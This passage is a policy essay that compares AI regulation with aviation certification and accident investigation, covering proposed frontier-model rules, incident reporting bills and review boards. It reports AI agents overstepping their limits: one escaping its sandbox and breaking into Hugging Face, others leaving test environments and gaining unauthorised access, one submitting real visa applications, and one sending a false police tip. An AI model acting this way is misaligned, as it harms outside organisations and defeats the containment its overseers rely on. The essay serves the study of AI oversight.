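Anthropic (2026) gave the details in a framework published with the essay. It applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The rules would cover a developer if it trained models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated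 research that could make the other three worse.

| Step | Airliner in the United States | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Detailed rules for structure, engines, systems and handling | No significant risk of catastrophe in the four areas |
| Testing | The manufacturer tests; FAA staff, or company employees acting for the FAA, check the results | The developer tests; an outside evaluator examines the models and reviews the developer's risk report |
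| Permission | The FAA must certify the aircraft before it carries passengers | The developer needs no certificate, but the government could bar new releases after a violation |
| Changes | The FAA must approve major design changes | The developer publishes new test results when a model is much more capable or has much weaker safeguards |
| After release | The FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet | The developer reports serious incidents within 15 days; the government could restrict a model in extreme cases |

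The biggest difference is whether developers need permission to release a model. In his essay, Amodei says the government should block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards, which sounds like certification. The framework offers lawmakers weaker and stronger options. A violation could be a missing report, a poor evaluation, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model is too dangerous. Under one option the agency would have to go to court, and under another it could not act on its own view of the risk. The outside evaluator reviews reports that the developer must publish only every six months, so a model could reach the public before an outsider had assessed it.

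The framework is stricter about evaluators' independence than American aviation regulation is. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, whereas Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work on the 737 MAX.

Amodei asked for more in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, letting the government block risky training, and making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Aviation has a partial equivalent to control over training, since a prototype needs permission for test flights. It has no equivalent to the waiting period, because an aircraft does not help design its successor.

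### Capture, standards and speed

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company bends regulation to its own advantage. In March 2026 Sacks objected to requiring companies to get Washington's permission to release models, according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). He acknowledged that Anthropic's motives might be ideological rather than commercial. By August he was saying Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences.

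Amodei replied that regulation can protect incumbents or restrain them, and that the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". According to Fortune (2026), he said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed down frontier companies. The revenue and spending thresholds support his claim, because they exempt small companies. Still, the richest developers can most easily pay for evaluators and reports, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the proposal.

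The capture theory doesn't fit the politics well. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was offering new powers to a government that had just punished it. In any case, a commercial motive doesn't make a rule bad. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, wanted federal certificates in the 1920s partly to reassure customers.

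AI has no agreed equivalent of an airworthiness standard. Airliner rules require that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate this from the failure rates of parts, but nobody can yet do the same for the chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the risk evaluations and outside audits in an OpenAI blueprint depend on earlier steps that the blueprint does not set out. Anthropic calls AI evaluation a young discipline and says that a mature body of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

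Supporters of regulation can reply that aviation regulators didn't wait for good standards either. The first American rules were short and simple, and regulators improved them as they learned. But the Comet shows that starting with a poor test is risky because people trust the result. A developer could repeat de Havilland's mistake by testing a version of a model that differs in an important way from the one it releases.

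AI also changes much faster than aircraft. De Havilland started designing the Comet in September 1946 and received a full certificate in early 1952. Amodei writes that in only four years AI models went from barely producing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A certification process as slow as the Comet's would approve models long after they were obsolete. Anthropic proposes requiring new test results only when a model becomes much more capable or its safeguards become much weaker, and having the agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. Developers would not have to wait for permission to release a model, but this would remove the check before release that makes certification valuable.

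Some writers combine rules with learning from use. An article from the University of North Dakota, reposted by Vivaero (2025), offers aviation as a model for AI and credits confidential reporting, data analysis and lessons from past crashes. Bauranov's article on robotaxis also draws on crash lessons and oversight. A researcher quoted in Stanford Report (2025) compares driverless taxis with early aviation, where progress came in small steps and with "some amount of risk-taking". Taxi companies began in a few places such as San Francisco, learned from many miles of driving there, and then expanded. Gradual expansion works well for taxis because a mistake usually harms only the people nearby and the company can stop its cars. The approach is harder to apply to a model that millions of people start using on the same day, though a developer can also release a model to a few users first.

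### Failures that allow no second attempt

An industry can learn from a crash only if someone survives to study it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the most dangerous AI failure would leave no one to do so. In their view, engineers can experiment safely on AI systems only while those systems are too weak to overpower humanity. The first system strong enough to do so would operate in conditions that no earlier test had reproduced, and if the safety methods failed then, there would be no chance to correct them. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

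LeCun replies that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but will not wipe out humanity. He sees no link between intelligence and a desire to dominate. He also thinks engineers can build objectives into a system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them. He told TIME that designing these limits would be somewhat like writing laws for people. But in the same interview he called AI safety a problem "that we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system. LeCun, Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore all predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody had built.

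Aviation's record can't settle this dispute, because even the worst crash kills only the people on board and some on the ground, and a regulator can then stop the rest of the fleet from flying. The Comet does show that a second attempt can fail too. After the Elba crash, capable engineers with every reason to be careful fixed every cause they could think of but missed the real one.

Amodei thinks aircraft are the best comparison for AI "at least at the current stage", but he says the most powerful systems may soon be more like material for nuclear weapons. If so, he writes, governments may need stricter rules than the ones he has proposed.

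## 2016 to December 2026: proposals for a body to investigate AI incidents

Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts against its developer's or user's intent in a way that could cause it. In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board. He wanted independent experts to review important systems before release, monitor them in use and investigate their failures. In American aviation, the FAA does the first two jobs and the NTSB does the third.

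The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, adopted another aviation practice by keeping a shared record of failures. Its editors rely mostly on press reports, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose. In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, proposed filling that gap by requiring companies to report serious incidents. Other reports would be voluntary, and a board would investigate.

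### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest the United States came to testing such a body was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which dealt with computer intrusions rather than AI. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in February 2022 with fifteen part-time members. Some were officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and others worked for companies such as Google and Verizon. An official of the Department of Homeland Security chaired the board, which could not compel anyone to give evidence.

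It published three reports. The first, in 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, free software used in thousands of products. The second, in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some teenagers, who had broken into large companies using simple techniques.

The third report, in 2024, was by far the harshest. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a probable explanation for the theft of the key and told the board two months later that the explanation was inaccurate. Microsoft then took four more months to correct it publicly, while the board kept asking about it. The board got the public account corrected without any legal powers, but Microsoft had chosen to cooperate,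 and a company with more to hide could have refused.

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to make its Cyber Safety Review Board permanent and let it issue subpoenas. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing on the board in January 2024, but Congress never passed the change. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board's. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies.

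An executive order had created the board, so the next administration could remove all its members in a day. The NTSB has a statutory basis, which gives it stronger but not complete protection. President Donald Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair in May 2025, but the agency still finished its investigation of the Washington collision.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cybersecurity incident involving two of its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, published by the office of Representative Ted Lieu. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic later warned that its own models had also left test environments and gained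 unauthorised access to other organisations, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*.

After an air accident, the airline must notify the NTSB immediately. OpenAI told the public about the breach and notified European Union authorities. California has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, but state officials said the breach did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara. A break-in that hurts nobody can easily fall outside all of California's triggers. Most require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only where this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

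The next step in aviation is to secure the wreckage and the flight recorders. Hugging Face could examine its own systems, but only OpenAI could show what its agent had been told to do and what it did inside the test. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, wants the law to specify which data developers must keep, since existing reporting rules are too vague about this.

No one was required to hold an independent inquiry. GovAI describes the investigation that followed as limited and voluntary, and EU rules do not require an external one. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Derek Johnson, 2026) says that AI companies give outside testers such as METR and Redwood Research limited access but control its scope, terms and time frame. This is nearly the reverse of the NTSB's party system, in which a government employee leads the investigation and the manufacturer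 takes part.

The investigation did give the public some findings. GovAI says it produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. One is how much the model is to blame. At a House hearing on 2 December 2026, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected to talk of AI going "rogue", saying that people had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has also said companies' deliberate lowering of safeguards during tests contributed to the recent hacks. An NTSB report could name both the model's behaviour and the company's decisions as causes, just as the Board's report on the Washington collision named several causes.

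The last two steps, recommendations and follow-up, had no official equivalent. OpenAI could change its own tests, but no investigator had the job of recommending changes to other developers and later asking whether they had made them.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

The GovAI brief responds to these gaps. Most of its recommendations have a close counterpart in aviation.

| GovAI's recommendation | Counterpart in US aviation |
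|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Partial: operators must report certain dangerous events, such as some near collisions; pilots report many others voluntarily |
| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | The NTSB investigates crashes on test flights |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | The NTSB |
| Make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it | Registration marks and transponders, which broadcast an aircraft's identity |
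| Specify the data that developers must preserve | Mandatory flight recorders, and rules against disturbing wreckage |
| Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | The waiver of penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Partial: the NTSB tracks its recommendations but cannot impose them; the FAA can order repairs |

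The recommendation on testing matters most for the Hugging Face case, because a law that covers only released products would not apply to it. Aviation has a good precedent for investigating accidents during testing. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed on a test flight in New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The NTSB found that the company had set the take-off speeds too low. The aircraft had rolled unexpectedly on two earlier test flights, which Gulfstream had not investigated properly. No passenger had yet flown on the type, but the investigation still served future passengers and other companies' test crews.

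Identifying an AI agent is harder than identifying an aircraft. An aircraft has one registration, and someone can usually see it or find the wreckage, whereas an agent on another company's network may look like any other program. Its developer may not notice that it is there. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by the Australian government in June 2026, but the company learned of it only in August. According to Australia's prime minister, OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten only the delay between discovery and reporting.

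GovAI's last recommendation calls for powers the NTSB doesn't have. Making a developer plan a repair and checking the work are jobs for a regulator, so adopting all seven recommendations would require an investigator and a regulator, or one body that does both.

### Boards before Congress

The bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in September 2026 is the closest copy of the NTSB. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. As at the NTSB, the president would choose five people, subject to Senate approval. Each would serve for five years, and one party could hold at most three of the seats. According to Johnson, it could subpoena witnesses, employ its own engineers and forensic experts, and study near misses and gaps in federal oversight. It would work separately from enforcement and assign no legal fault or liability, which should make witnesses somewhat more willing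 to talk.

These terms would fix the main weaknesses of the Cyber Safety Review Board. But the proposed board would review AI-led hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face is a private company that hosts software. The board might have no authority over the kind of case that prompted the proposal unless it treated the breach as a near miss or a weakness in the AI supply chain, which the bill also covers.

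A bipartisan bill followed in November. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it came amid a series of technology outages, and that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for AI agents used by the federal government. A review board with support from both parties is more likely to survive a change of administration, provided Congress gives it the fixed terms and legal powers that the earlier board lacked.

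Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board to set and enforce standards. The board would resemble the FAA more than the NTSB. If it also investigated incidents, it would have to judge its own standards, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did after 1940. Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 29 September 2026, but Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). On the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

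An earlier Warner bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, proposes a reporting system closer to the pilots' one. The government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would collect voluntary reports of AI incidents from companies, researchers and others while protecting the confidentiality of those affected. A separate Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would develop tests and best practices. Its members would include technical experts from AI companies, who could not vote on matters that directly benefited them or their employers.

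The reporting would be voluntary, but the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, calls this effectively a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing. The bill has been introduced but has gone no further, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

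Other bills would require developers to report incidents but would not create a body to investigate them. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days after discovering dangerous activity to tell the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to Congress, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would give developers 72 hours. A fast report helps officials limit the damage, but engineers rarely understand a complicated failure within three days. In aviation, the NTSB publishes early facts and takes a year or more to determine the causes.

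### The White House process and Utah

The federal government started building a reporting process in October 2026 without waiting for Congress. Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of the form, but when the practice page failed to load, it found the real form and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

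The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. The day after the task force's first formal meeting, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for developers. The practices include preserving evidence, keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, looking for root causes, and strengthening controls before restarting the system. The agencies also set up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with them.

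The guidance covers several of GovAI's points, including near misses and incidents in testing. But the developer investigates itself, and the reports go to government agencies rather than an independent board. The Commerce Department's centre for advanced AI is formally independent, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An investigator in that position would find it hard to criticise the administration's decisions about AI, as the Bureau of Air Commerce found it hard to blame its own radio beam.

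Utah offers a smaller setting in which to try the idea. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy exempts some companies from certain rules while it watches how their products work. Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, has proposed that officials, developers and industry experts jointly investigate when such a product causes harm. Sipics modelled the plan on aviation and health care, and it puts finding root causes ahead of punishment. Companies would sign a pledge to publish the findings, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*

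The pledge is voluntary, but Utah can offer companies exemptions they want in return. The office that grants the exemptions would also help investigate the results, so it would have a reason to play down a failure. The plan is still a proposal, and Sipics says a national version is "a ways off".

### Defining and counting incidents

Investigators need a definition of an AI safety incident to know which events to investigate. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, notes that no definition is universally agreed. It proposes starting with the OECD's definitions, which separate incidents that have caused harm from hazards that plausibly could. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

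Whether a rule covers the visa applications depends on its wording. California's law would probably not cover them, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe was near. The federal guidance counts any significant action that nobody instructed and that breaches the limits an operator has set, even if no outsider is affected, so Hoefer thinks it covers the applications. The guidance excludes cases caused primarily by an attacker's instructions. Three of the FRONTIER Act's four triggers require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

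A broad definition of an incident could overwhelm investigators with trivial reports. Aviation avoids this by collecting reports widely but investigating selectively. The NTSB does not send a team to every event that pilots report to NASA. An AI board could likewise open full investigations only into the most serious cases and use the rest to look for patterns.

Dividing an airline's accidents by its flights gives an accident rate, but there is no public total of AI use from which to calculate a similar rate. Twenty unwanted visa applications could mean a common failure or a very rare one, depending on how many times Anthropic ran the test. A growing incident database may only reflect more use or more press attention. Developers could report how many tasks their agents attempted, though a task may last a few seconds or several days. An investigator can do useful work without a rate, as the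 Comet inquiry did when it found the crack, but would need one to show that AI was becoming safer.

AI is also used in hospitals, hiring, cars and computer networks, and no single staff could be expert in all of them. The NTSB investigates aircraft, rail, ship, pipeline and road accidents, so one agency can cover different industries, but all of its work concerns transport. A narrower AI board could investigate failures of frontier models and leave medical devices or vehicles to the agencies that specialize in them. The board and those agencies would still have to work together when the same model failed in several settings.

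### Secrets and lawsuits

Companies worry about what investigators might reveal. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told ArcaMax that one AI bill's audit and data-sharing duties "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". Federal law limits the NTSB's freedom to publish aircraft makers' trade secrets. With AI, a full account of how a model broke into a system could also teach someone else to do it. A board could withhold the method and still say which safeguard failed, but outsiders would then find its conclusions harder to check.

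Fear of lawsuits is a deeper problem. A candid report sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value this as much as a safety researcher would. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A company that expects criticism or a lawsuit for reporting late may be tempted not to report at all.

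Aviation limits the use of NTSB reports in court and gives pilots a waiver, which reduces this danger without removing liability. GovAI suggests testing a safe harbour before adopting one widely. This seems sensible, because a large AI company has far more lawyers than a pilot and could use broad protection to hide careless decisions.

At the December hearing, Republicans and industry groups preferred to enforce existing law. Representative Eric Burlison asked what use a rule would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. This is a stronger objection to detailed technical standards than to an investigator, whose methods need not change with every model. Existing law also has a gap, because the main federal hacking statute requires intent, and in many of the reported cases no person had asked the agent to break in. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested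 making developers criminally liable for such hacks. That would give companies a strong reason to prevent them, but also to keep quiet about any that nobody else had noticed, unless Congress also protected companies that report them.
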